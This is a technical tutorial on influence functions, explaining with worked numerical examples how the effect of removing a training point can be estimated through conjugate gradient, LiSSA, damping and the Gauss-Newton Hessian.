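# Estimating the effect of removing one training point with conjugate gradient, LiSSA and damping

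## How the effect of removing a training point can be estimated without retraining

Influence functions predict how a fitted model would change if one point were removed from its training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, largely to study how much an estimate depends on individual observations. Machine-learning researchers now use them to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, to find mislabelled data, and to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect directly, by training again without that example and comparing the new model with the old one. Doing this for all n examples takes n further training runs, which is impractical for models that need a lot of compute to train. An influence function replaces each of those runs with a calculation at the parameters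 from the original run.

The one hard step in the calculation is solving a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as the model has parameters. For a large neural network, no computer can solve this system directly, so practitioners use iterative methods. The two standard ones are conjugate gradient and LiSSA, a stochastic method. Practitioners usually add a small constant, called the damping term, to the matrix before running either method. An accurate solution to the system does not guarantee that the estimate will agree with actual retraining.

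### The trained model and its Hessian

Let θ be the model's parameters, a list of p numbers, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the example z. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the mean loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and θ̂ denotes that minimiser. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that revived the technique for deep learning, count any regularisation term (a penalty on large parameters) as part of L, and the derivation below does the same. Leave-one-out retraining without the example z gives a different minimiser, θ̂₋z. The quantity to predict is the difference θ̂₋z − θ̂, or the change that this difference makes to the loss on some test example.

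The estimate uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the list of the p first derivatives of the loss on z, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. At the minimiser θ̂, the gradients of single examples are generally not zero, but they cancel, so the gradient of the mean loss is zero. The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss at θ̂. It describes how the gradient of the mean loss changes as the parameters change, and so how sharply the loss curves around the minimum.

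An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only scales, so that Hv = μv for some number μ, the eigenvalue. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature of the mean loss along v. The loss curves sharply upwards along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue and only slightly along one with a small positive eigenvalue. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue it curves downwards, which cannot happen at a minimum. The derivation assumes that R is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with every eigenvalue of H above zero. H is then positive definite, so it has an inverse.

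### The derivation

The trick is to turn removal, which is all or nothing, into something gradual. Give the example z a little extra weight ε and let θ̂(ε) be the minimiser of

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = −1/n the extra weight cancels z's weight of 1/n in the mean, leaving the loss on the other n − 1 examples. These terms are still weighted by 1/n rather than 1/(n − 1), but a constant factor does not change the minimiser. So θ̂(0) = θ̂ and θ̂(−1/n) = θ̂₋z, and the task is to estimate the second from the first.

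For every ε the gradient of the weighted objective vanishes at its own minimiser:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε. By the chain rule, the first term contributes the Hessian of R times dθ̂/dε. The second contributes ∇L(z) itself, plus ε times the second-derivative matrix of L(z) times dθ̂/dε. At ε = 0 that last piece drops out, which leaves

H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z),

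with all derivatives taken at θ̂. This derivative is the influence function of z on the parameters. To estimate the effect of removal, follow the tangent line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n:

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).

For a test example the chain rule supplies one more factor, the gradient of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

These two expressions are the influence estimates. A positive value means that removing z raises the test loss, so z was helping. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they define influence as the effect of adding weight to z. Some authors use the sum of the losses instead of the mean, which makes their H larger by a factor of n, so their formulas have no separate factor of 1/n.

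The inverse Hessian divides the component of ∇L(z) along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors by the matching eigenvalue. If two directions have eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, a gradient of the same size moves the parameters a thousand times further along the second. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) observes that the exact leave-one-out change is also largest when the example's gradient lines up with the flat directions of the loss. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points, so an example can shift the model easily in directions that the rest of the data barely constrains.

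Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two-class problems, shows what each factor contributes. With labels y = ±1, inputs x and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the estimated change in test loss is

(1/n) · y_test · y · σ(−y_test θ̂ᵀx_test) · σ(−y θ̂ᵀx) · x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

The factor σ(−y θ̂ᵀx) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of the training example, so examples that the model fits badly get more weight. The last factor compares the training and test inputs through a product weighted by H⁻¹. Koh and Liang tried leaving out H⁻¹ for a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST data set of digit images. Every training 7 then appeared helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the plain product of two images is never negative either. In fact, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

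### Quadratic in the parameters, first-order in the weight

Influence functions use second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, but only the first derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the weight ε. Calling the method "second-order" can be confusing because the term could refer to the expansion of the loss in the parameters or the expansion of the trained parameters in ε.

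We can also derive the influence estimate without ε. If δ is the displacement from θ̂, the mean loss near the minimum is roughly R(θ̂) + ½ δᵀHδ, with no linear term because the gradient is zero at θ̂. Removing z subtracts (1/n)L(z), which is roughly a constant plus (1/n)∇L(z)ᵀδ. Minimising the resulting expression over δ gives the influence estimate, δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z). The approximation thus treats the full training loss as quadratic but the removed example's loss as linear, so H still includes the curvature z contributed.

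The Newton step corrects exactly this. Newton's method minimises a function by jumping to the bottom of its local quadratic model, and a single step of it on the loss of the remaining data, started from θ̂, gives

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) (H − (1/n)∇²L(z))⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇²L(z) is the second-derivative matrix of the removed example alone. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) puts the two formulas side by side in this form, and the matrix is the only difference between them. When the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, the quadratic model is the loss, and the Newton step lands on the retrained parameters exactly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, accordingly bound its error by a quantity that involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss.

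For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the squared loss L(x, θ) = ½(x − θ)², and the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean of the data, θ̂ = 4, minimises the mean loss. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so leave-one-out retraining changes the parameter by −2.

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ̂ − 10 = −6. The Hessian H is the mean of the examples' second derivatives, which are all 1, so H = 1. The influence estimate is therefore ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, a quarter short of the true change, −2. The Newton step replaces H with 1 − ¼ = ¾, the curvature from the three remaining numbers, and gives ¼ × (4/3) × (−6) = −2, which is exact.

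An estimate that is second-order in ε falls between the two. It is obtained by differentiating the optimality condition a second time and keeping the ε² term of the Taylor series. In the example that term is −0.375, which brings the estimate to −1.875. The next term is about −0.094, and the terms −1.5, −0.375, −0.094, … form a geometric series with sum −2. The Newton step in effect sums the whole series, which is possible because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the ε² term also contains third derivatives of the loss, which the Newton step does not use.

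The missing terms matter with four data points but usually matter less with many. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) note that for a single example the first-order term scales with 1/n and the second-order term with 1/n². They developed their second-order estimate for the removal of large groups. They scale ε differently, so that removal corresponds to ε = −1, and they raise the weights of the other examples to keep the total the same, which changes the numbers slightly. For the four data points, their first-order estimate is already −2, because a mean whose weights always add up to one is a linear function of ε.

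Even when the parameter change is exact, the predicted change in test loss can be wrong. If the test point in the example is 5, its loss is ½ at θ = 4 and 4½ at θ = 2, so retraining raises it by 4. The gradient of the test loss at θ̂ is −1, and multiplying it by the exact parameter change of −2 predicts a rise of only 2. The influence estimate predicts 1.5. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes the same limitation in its Newton-step estimate, which for quadratic losses is exact except for the error from linearizing the evaluated loss. Evaluating the test loss at the shifted parameters avoids this error but requires a separate evaluation for every removed example.

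The Newton step is more accurate than the influence estimate, and its formula is only slightly different, but it is rarely used in large-scale work. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that the influence estimate uses the same inverse Hessian whichever example is removed, whereas the Newton step needs a different inverse for each example. Generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, allow a shortcut. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that, for these models, the Newton step for one example equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself supplies. In the four-number example, h is ¼, so the Newton step is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. Neural networks have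 no such one-number correction in general, because an example's second-derivative matrix can have many non-zero eigenvalues.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of slightly reducing an observation's weight comes from *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum that Louis Jaeckel wrote at Bell Laboratories in June 1972. The jackknife, by then an established method, gauges an estimate's variance and bias by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing the estimate. Jaeckel proposed giving the observation slightly less weight instead and taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero. For an estimate defined as the root of an equation, he obtained a derivative that, for a single parameter, is −∇L(z)/H in the notation above. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on robust statistics presented the influence function under the name "influence curve".

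Cook (1977) noted in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* that the effect of deleting an observation in least squares can be computed from the one full fit, without fitting n further regressions. Deleting observation i changes the coefficients by −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − vᵢ), where X is the matrix of inputs, rᵢ the observation's residual and vᵢ its leverage. This is the Newton step, which is exact for squared loss. Cook used it to define a distance between the fits with and without the observation, scaled by the full fit's confidence region. In a well-known set of employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1951 had the greatest effect on the fit, although 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error. Daryl Pregibon extended the one-step approach to logistic regression in 1981. Both statisticians worked with small data sets and few parameters, so they could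 easily invert the matrix.

### Avoiding the Hessian

Forming and inverting the Hessian, H, is the main obstacle in a neural network. With n training examples and p parameters, each example contributes a p × p matrix of second derivatives, so forming H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. Koh and Liang's ten-class logistic regression on MNIST had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. A network of one million parameters, tiny by present standards, has a Hessian of 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

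The influence estimate requires only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, which one can compute from Hessian-vector products (HVPs) of the form Hv without forming H⁻¹ itself. Each HVP takes little computation. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to calculate it exactly by differentiating the gradient computation along v. Current software commonly computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the parameters. Automatic differentiation, which also supplies the gradients for training, handles both differentiations.

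We can check the recipe on a loss with two parameters, a²b. Its gradient is (2ab, a²), and the inner product of the gradient with v = (v₁, v₂) is 2ab·v₁ + a²·v₂. Differentiating this with respect to a and b gives (2b·v₁ + 2a·v₂, 2a·v₁). Multiplying v by the Hessian, which has rows (2b, 2a) and (2a, 0), gives the same result, but the recipe gets there without forming the matrix. This saves nothing with two parameters, but with a million it means storing a few vectors of a million entries each instead of a matrix of 10¹² entries.

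For the loss of a single example, an HVP takes about as long as a gradient, typically in proportion to p. For the mean loss over the training set, it takes time in proportion to np, about one pass through the data. An HVP multiplies a vector by H, but the estimate requires multiplying a vector v by the inverse of H. The result is the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), the vector u that satisfies Hu = v. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA both find u by improving a guess step by step, using H only through HVPs. Each solution takes many HVPs, sometimes thousands, so the number of separate systems to solve is important.

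Here the shape of the formula helps. The test-loss estimate is ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) divided by n, and since H is symmetric one can attach the inverse to either gradient. Koh and Liang attach it to the test side. They solve once for

s_test = H⁻¹∇L(test),

and the estimate for any training example is then (1/n) times the inner product of s_test with that example's gradient. For their 55,000 MNIST images this means one IHVP and 55,000 gradients for each test image, where attaching the inverse to the training side would mean 55,000 IHVPs. Someone who wants the effect of a single training example on many test points should do the reverse and solve once for H⁻¹∇L(z). The Newton step allows only this second arrangement, because its matrix is the same for every test point but changes with the example removed.

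### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

All of this assumes that H has an inverse and no negative eigenvalues. Neither is safe to assume for neural networks, because the loss is not convex in the parameters and training normally stops before they reach an exact minimum. A common remedy is to replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G.

Its definition separates the model from the loss. The model turns an input and the parameters into outputs f (for a classifier, one score per class), and the loss then compares f with the correct answer. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let C be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Differentiating twice by the chain rule gives, for one example,

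∇²L = JᵀCJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ.

The first term contains the curvature of the loss, and the second contains the curvature of the model, with each output's second-derivative matrix weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. G is the mean of the first term over the training set. It is the Hessian we would get if the outputs were linear in the parameters around their current values.

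G has no negative eigenvalues because vᵀGv is never negative for any vector v. For each example, vᵀJᵀCJv equals (Jv)ᵀC(Jv), the curvature of the loss along the output change Jv. The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the outputs, so this curvature is never negative, and neither is its mean over examples, vᵀGv. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ, then vᵀGv is μ times the squared length of v, so μ cannot be negative. This holds however the network maps parameters to outputs.

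The smallest two-layer network shows that G removes negative eigenvalues but can still have zero ones. Let the output be the product ab of two parameters, with target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the point is a saddle and H is useless for an influence estimate. J is (b, a) = (0, 0) there, so G is zero and has no negative eigenvalue. At the minimum a = b = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is zero, so the second term of the chain rule vanishes and G equals H. Both have eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which a grows and b shrinks so that their product stays the same, and the data do not determine where the parameters should be along it.

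G can therefore still lack an inverse, and it always does when the network has more parameters than the total number of outputs across the training set. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review of the method in deep learning, replace H⁻¹ in the estimate with (G + λI)⁻¹, where the damping term λ makes every eigenvalue positive. For linear and logistic regression, G equals H because the outputs are linear in the parameters, which makes the second term zero. In a network, the two matrices can differ wherever the gradient of the training loss with respect to the outputs is nonzero. Products with G take about as much computation as products with H (multiply v by J, then by C, then by Jᵀ), so an iterative solver can use either matrix.

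## Conjugate gradient: solving the system with the whole training set

Conjugate gradient (CG) solves Hu = v by turning it into a minimisation problem. Define

φ(u) = ½uᵀHu − vᵀu.

The gradient of φ is Hu − v, which is zero exactly where Hu = v. If H is positive definite, φ is shaped like a bowl and has only one such point, its minimum. The vector v is the gradient of either a test example or a training example, depending on which one is multiplied by the inverse in the influence formula. The matrix can be H or G, with or without damping, provided all its eigenvalues are positive. If the matrix had a negative eigenvalue, φ would decrease without limit along the corresponding direction and have no minimum.

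Hestenes and Stiefel (1952), in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, presented the algorithm as an alternative to Gaussian elimination for computing machines. They listed several advantages, including that it needs little storage and leaves the matrix unaltered.

### The algorithm

Start at u₀ = 0. The residual r = v − Hu is the amount by which the current guess fails to satisfy the equations. It is also minus the gradient of φ, so it points in the direction in which φ falls fastest. At the start the residual r₀ is v, and the first search direction d₀ is r₀. Step k then consists of five calculations:

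1. the step length, αₖ = rₖᵀrₖ / (dₖᵀHdₖ)
2. the new guess, uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + αₖdₖ
3. the new residual, rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − αₖHdₖ
4. the correction factor, βₖ₊₁ = rₖ₊₁ᵀrₖ₊₁ / (rₖᵀrₖ)
5. the new search direction, dₖ₊₁ = rₖ₊₁ + βₖ₊₁dₖ

The step length takes the guess to the lowest point of φ along dₖ. Computing the step length already produces Hdₖ, so the new residual requires no second HVP. Each step therefore takes one HVP and a few inner products, and the computer has to hold four vectors: u, r, d and Hd. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, these vectors take up 16 gigabytes.

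Without the correction in the last line, the algorithm would be steepest descent, which always follows the residual. The correction makes the search directions conjugate, meaning that dᵢᵀHdⱼ = 0 for any two different directions. The slope of φ along dᵢ is dᵢᵀ(Hu − v), and adding a multiple of dⱼ to u changes this slope by the same multiple of dᵢᵀHdⱼ, which is zero. So once φ is minimized along one direction, it stays minimized along that direction as the algorithm moves along the others. Steepest descent lacks this property, so it tends to zigzag and partly undo its earlier progress.

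This is also why p steps are enough. Conjugate directions are linearly independent, so p of them span the whole space, and the exact solution u* is some combination Σ σᵢdᵢ. Multiplying this sum by dₖᵀH removes every term except the k-th and gives σₖ = dₖᵀv / (dₖᵀHdₖ), which involves no direction other than dₖ. The textbook chapter *Conjugate Gradient Methods* proves that these coefficients are exactly the step lengths αₖ, so after at most p steps the guess equals u*.

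The algorithm does not need to store all the earlier directions to keep each new one conjugate to them. The new residual is orthogonal to every earlier search direction, and for any direction dᵢ before the latest one, dₖ, the vector Hdᵢ is a combination of those same directions. The new residual is therefore already conjugate to all of them except dₖ, and a single factor, βₖ₊₁, makes the new direction conjugate to dₖ as well. This holds only if the first direction is the initial residual and the matrix stays the same throughout.

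It also assumes exact arithmetic. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, warn that even on a high-precision machine, the guesses can differ significantly from those of an exact calculation after only 5 to 10 steps. Part of the problem is that the shortcut for the residual gets no feedback from the current guess, so rounding errors accumulate. Shewchuk (1994), in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain*, points this out and recommends recomputing v − Hu from scratch now and then, which takes one extra HVP each time.

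### A system with one sharp and one flat direction

If H = diag(1, 0.1) and v = (1, 1), the first coordinate is a sharp direction and the second is ten times flatter. Dividing each entry of v by the corresponding eigenvalue of H gives the solution, u* = (1, 10).

CG starts with r₀ = d₀ = (1, 1). The step length is 2/1.1 = 1.818, so the first guess is (1.818, 1.818), which is too large in the sharp direction and far too small in the flat one. The new residual is (−0.818, 0.818), which gives β₁ = 0.669 and a second search direction of (−0.149, 1.488). The two search directions are conjugate but not perpendicular, since 1 × (−0.149) + 0.1 × 1.488 = 0. The second step length is 5.5, which gives (1, 10), the exact answer.

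Steepest descent takes the same first step, but its second step follows the residual and reaches only (0.33, 3.31). Each step multiplies the error by 0.818, so steepest descent needs 35 steps to bring the error below a thousandth of its starting size.

Both entries of v are 1, but the flat direction accounts for 99% of the solution's squared length. The part of the system that is hardest to solve can therefore contribute the most to the answer.

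### How many steps it takes

For a network with millions of parameters, p steps are out of the question. CG is useful because it often comes close to the solution much sooner. Let eₖ = u* − uₖ be the error after k steps, and measure its size by √(eₖᵀHeₖ), which gives more weight to sharp directions. The standard bound is

√(eₖᵀHeₖ) ≤ 2 ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ √(e₀ᵀHe₀),

where κ is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

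Suppose the largest eigenvalue of G is 270 and the smallest is 0. With a damping term of 5, the eigenvalues run from 5 to 275, so κ = 55. The fraction in the bound is then 0.762, and the right-hand side falls to 0.001 of the starting error after about 28 steps. With a damping term of 0.01, κ is about 27,000, the fraction is 0.988, and the same reduction takes about 620 steps. When κ is large, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to √κ, so a damping term 500 times smaller requires about √500 ≈ 22 times as many steps. The corresponding bound for steepest descent contains κ instead of √κ, and the same reduction takes about 190 steps with a damping term of 5 and about 93,000 with 0.01.

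These figures are worst-case guarantees, and CG can do far better. Looking at the error along each eigenvector shows when. After k steps, uₖ is a linear combination of v, Hv, …, Hᵏ⁻¹v, so the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ equals its starting value times q(μ), where q is a polynomial of degree k with q(0) = 1. The polynomial is the same for all eigenvectors, and CG produces the one that minimizes φ. Gradient descent, including its accelerated versions, also multiplies the errors by such a polynomial, so in exact arithmetic it cannot reach a lower φ with the same number of HVPs.

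In the two-direction system, the polynomial after one step is 1 − 1.818μ, which equals −0.818 at the eigenvalue 1 and 0.818 at the eigenvalue 0.1. Multiplying the starting error (1, 10) by these values gives the error of the first guess, (−0.818, 8.18). After two steps the polynomial is (1 − μ)(1 − 10μ), which is zero at both eigenvalues.

Conjugate gradient needs at most m steps when the matrix has m distinct eigenvalues, however many parameters there are, because a polynomial of degree m can be zero at all m eigenvalues. Damping changes every zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian to λ, so together they count as one distinct eigenvalue, even if there are millions of them.

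Tight clusters are nearly as good as repeated eigenvalues, since a polynomial that is zero at the centre of a cluster is small throughout it. Suppose ten eigenvalues are spread out between 1 and 270 and all the others lie between 0.01 and 0.02. The condition number is still 27,000. But ten steps give the polynomial enough zeros to remove the error along the ten sharp directions, and the remaining eigenvalues have a condition number of 2, so another five steps are enough. About 15 steps therefore achieve what the general bound guarantees only after 620. The damping term helps create such a cluster, because adding λ to eigenvalues much smaller than λ leaves them all close to λ.

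Martens and Sutskever use the same polynomials to explain why CG tends to converge in sharp directions first. In the two-direction system, a zero at the sharp eigenvalue, 1, removes the error there and multiplies the error in the flat direction by 0.9. A zero at the flat eigenvalue, 0.1, would multiply the error in the sharp direction by −9. The best polynomial therefore has its first zeros among the large eigenvalues, unless the flat direction allows a much larger reduction in φ. If CG stops early, it usually has not yet converged in the flat directions.

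### Preconditioning

One can also precondition the system by rewriting it in new coordinates û = Cu, chosen so that the eigenvalues of the new matrix C⁻ᵀHC⁻¹ lie closer together than those of H. The algorithm hardly changes. Given P = CᵀC, each step solves Py = r, uses y instead of r to build the search direction, and replaces rᵀr with rᵀy in the formulas for α and β. The exact solution u stays the same.

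A good preconditioner resembles H but is easy to invert. With P = H, CG would finish in one step, but solving Py = r would be as hard as the original problem. In the two-direction system, H is already diagonal, so using P = H is practical. It gives y = (1, 10) and a step length of 1, so CG reaches the exact solution in one step.

For neural networks the obvious choice is a diagonal P, which takes no more memory than a gradient. No efficient algorithm is known to compute the exact diagonal of the Hessian for general functions. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, instead summed the squared gradients of the individual training examples, added λ to each entry and raised the result to the power 0.75 to moderate extreme values. Martens and Sutskever report that diagonal preconditioners work well for deep feedforward networks, where the scale of the curvature changes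 from layer to layer, and help less with recurrent networks, which use the same parameters at every time step. A more elaborate choice is EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to G.

A preconditioner also changes the order in which the directions converge, which affects the answer if the run stops early. Martens and Sutskever caution that preconditioned CG may move along very flat directions that plain CG would hardly have moved along. In their experience, the quadratic model of a neural network's loss is often unreliable in those directions.

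### From training networks to estimating influence

Koh and Liang cite Martens to support using far fewer than p steps. Martens studied Hessian-free optimisation, which trains a network by Newton's method but uses CG to compute each Newton step only approximately. Researchers in numerical optimisation had used this truncated form of CG for decades, but Martens found that existing implementations either did not work for neural networks or were grossly impractical. His changes included using G instead of H, adjusting the damping term during training, and starting each CG run from the previous run's solution.

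He tested the method on deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Earlier work had trained them layer by layer before fine-tuning the whole network. On a data set of synthetic curves, Hessian-free optimisation from a random start reached a lower training error than the layer-by-layer approach (0.11 against 0.74) and a lower test error (0.20 against 0.82). On MNIST its training error was also lower (1.64 against 2.31), but its test error was slightly higher (2.78 against 2.72). These results showed that CG could extract useful curvature information from a deep network in hundreds of steps or fewer.

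They do not show that the same number of steps is enough for an influence estimate. In training, a rough solution only has to improve the loss, and the next update can correct its errors using a new gradient. An influence calculation solves the system only once, so any error in the solution remains in the estimate.

Descriptions of the solver in the influence literature vary. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) lists truncated non-linear CG as one of the two methods that Koh and Liang used. Non-linear CG extends the algorithm above to minimising functions that are not quadratic. The two are the same on a quadratic such as φ when the step lengths are exact.

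### Why every step uses all the data

Each exact HVP takes a pass through the training data, so the 620 steps that the bound requires with a damping term of 0.01 would take about 620 passes for one test example. Even 28 passes would be more than many language models make over their data in training. Each new test example also requires a new run, because the search directions depend on v. If H is small enough to store, it can therefore be better to factor it once and reuse the factors for every v.

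Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) compare CG with stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*. CG converges linearly, so the error bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step, but every step needs a full pass over the training set. Stochastic gradient descent needs an HVP for only one example per step but converges sublinearly, so each further digit of accuracy takes more steps than the last.

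Running CG with a different minibatch, a small random sample of the data, at every step can give the wrong answer, as the two-direction system shows. Suppose the first minibatch has the Hessian diag(1, 0.15) and the second diag(1, 0.05), so that their average is the true H. Using the first for step one and the second for step two gives (−0.02, 13.5) instead of (1, 10). The answer is wrong even in the sharp direction, where both minibatches have the correct curvature. The second search direction is conjugate to the first only with respect to the first minibatch's matrix, so the second step spoils what the first achieved. Martens and Sutskever found that changing the minibatch at every step did not work well in practice and sometimes made CG diverge.

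Martens's remedy is to draw one fairly large minibatch, such as 7,500 of the 60,000 MNIST images, and keep it for the whole run. The matrix is then constant, so all of CG's guarantees hold again, but for the subsample's system. With only the first minibatch above, CG would converge to (1, 6.7), and with only the second, to (1, 20). More steps cannot reduce the error from subsampling, and the residual does not measure it, because the residual is also computed with the subsample's matrix.

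Averaging the solutions from many subsamples does not remove the error entirely. The average of 6.7 and 20 is 13.3 instead of the correct 10, because averaging inverses gives a different result from inverting the average. The error is largest in the flat direction, where the eigenvalue is so small that even a small absolute error in it is a large relative error.

A subsample can also miss some directions entirely. For a classifier with ten outputs and a million parameters, G has at most 75,000 non-zero eigenvalues when computed from 7,500 examples, but can have up to 600,000 when computed from 60,000. In directions where the subsample has no curvature, only the damping term limits the solution. If the true curvature along such a direction is 1 and λ is 0.01, the solver multiplies that component of v by 100 when the correct factor is 0.99. A larger subsample or more damping reduces the problem,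 but more damping also changes the system being solved.

### When to stop

The most common rule is to stop when the residual r satisfies ‖r‖ ≤ τ‖v‖ for some tolerance τ, such as 0.01. Many implementations also set a maximum number of steps. The residual is convenient because the algorithm computes it anyway, whereas the error u* − u is unknown. Since r = H(u* − u), the error along an eigenvector of H is the residual along it divided by the eigenvalue. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, a residual of 0.01 means an error of 10.

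For example, let H = diag(1, 0.001) and v = (1, 0.01), so that the solution is again (1, 10). The first CG step gives approximately (1, 0.01). The residual is then just under 1% of the length of v, so a tolerance of 0.01 would stop CG there, even though the second component is about 0.01 and should be 10.

The effect of this error on an influence estimate depends on the gradient of the training example. If the gradient is (1, 0.01), its inner product is 1.1 with the exact solution and 1.0 with the early guess. If the gradient is (0.01, 0.01), the inner products are 0.11 and 0.0101, so the early guess gives less than a tenth of the exact value. An unfinished run can therefore change the ranking of training examples as well as the size of their estimated effects.

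The residual can also mislead by growing while the guess improves. Hestenes and Stiefel noted that its length normally oscillates, and that in some systems it grows at every step except the last while the guess steadily approaches the solution. Martens observed similar behaviour in neural networks, where the squared residual fluctuated wildly and began to shrink towards zero only near the end of a run.

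He therefore based his stopping rule on φ, which never increases from one step to the next. CG stops when φ is negative and its relative improvement over the last k steps is less than 0.0005k, where k is 10 or a tenth of the steps so far, whichever is larger. Computing φ requires no extra HVP, because φ(u) = −½(v + r)ᵀu.

If CG starts from zero, the residual is always orthogonal to the current guess, so φ(uₖ) = −½vᵀuₖ. When v is the gradient of a training point's loss, vᵀuₖ divided by n is the current estimate of how much removing that point would raise its own loss. As φ falls, this estimate rises from zero towards the value given by the exact solution. In the last example, the estimate is 9% too low after the first step, while the residual is 1% and the error in the solution is more than 99%.

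Slow progress in φ can still be mistaken for convergence, because a flat direction may need many steps before it contributes much. The convergence bound has a similar weakness because it also weights error in sharp directions more heavily. If κ is 27,000, reducing this weighted error to 0.001 of its initial value guarantees only that the ordinary length of the error is at most 16% of its initial value. If κ is 55, the same reduction guarantees that it is less than 1%.

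## LiSSA: solving the system with random samples

Conjugate gradient needs the same matrix at every step, so each step has to process either the whole training set or one fixed subsample. LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, can draw new training examples at every step. A step then takes about as long as computing the gradient of a single example, however large the training set is. But LiSSA converges more slowly than conjugate gradient in flat directions, and its result contains random error, which can grow without limit if the settings are wrong.

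### A power series for the inverse

For any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

The same geometric series works for a matrix:

A⁻¹ = Σᵢ (I − A)ⁱ, with i running from 0 to infinity.

Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the matrix series reduces to the scalar series for 1/μ, so it converges when every eigenvalue of A lies strictly between 0 and 2. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2017), which introduced LiSSA, uses the stricter assumption that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. Every term of the scalar series is then nonnegative, so the partial sums approach 1/μ from below.

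Nobody has to compute the powers. Each partial sum equals I plus (I − A) times the previous partial sum. Multiplying by v turns this into a recursion on vectors, which starts from u = v and repeats

u ← v + (I − A)u.

Each iteration takes one HVP, because (I − A)u is just u minus Au.

In the system with H = diag(1, 0.1) and v = (1, 1), whose solution is (1, 10), the recursion goes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.9) and then to (1, 2.71). The component in the sharp direction is correct from the start because 1 − μ is zero there. In the flat direction, the value after k iterations is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺¹). It reaches 6.86 after ten iterations and takes 43 to come within 1% of the answer, while CG solves the system in two steps.

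After k iterations, the partial sum falls short by a fraction (1 − μ)ᵏ⁺¹ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. For an eigenvalue of 0.001, the shortfall takes about 1,000 iterations to drop to 37% and about 4,600 to drop to 1%. Stopping early makes the result too small in directions with small eigenvalues, much as extra damping would.

### Sampling the matrix

Unlike CG, the series recursion still works if the matrix changes between steps. At step j we can replace A with Xⱼ, the second-derivative matrix of one randomly chosen training example. After two steps the result is

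u₂ = v + (I − X₂)v + (I − X₂)(I − X₁)v.

X₁ and X₂ are independent and both have mean A, so the mean of the last product is (I − A)²v. Every term is correct on average, so u₂ is an unbiased estimate of the partial sum. Using the same example twice would bias the estimate, because the mean of (I − X)² also includes the variance of X.

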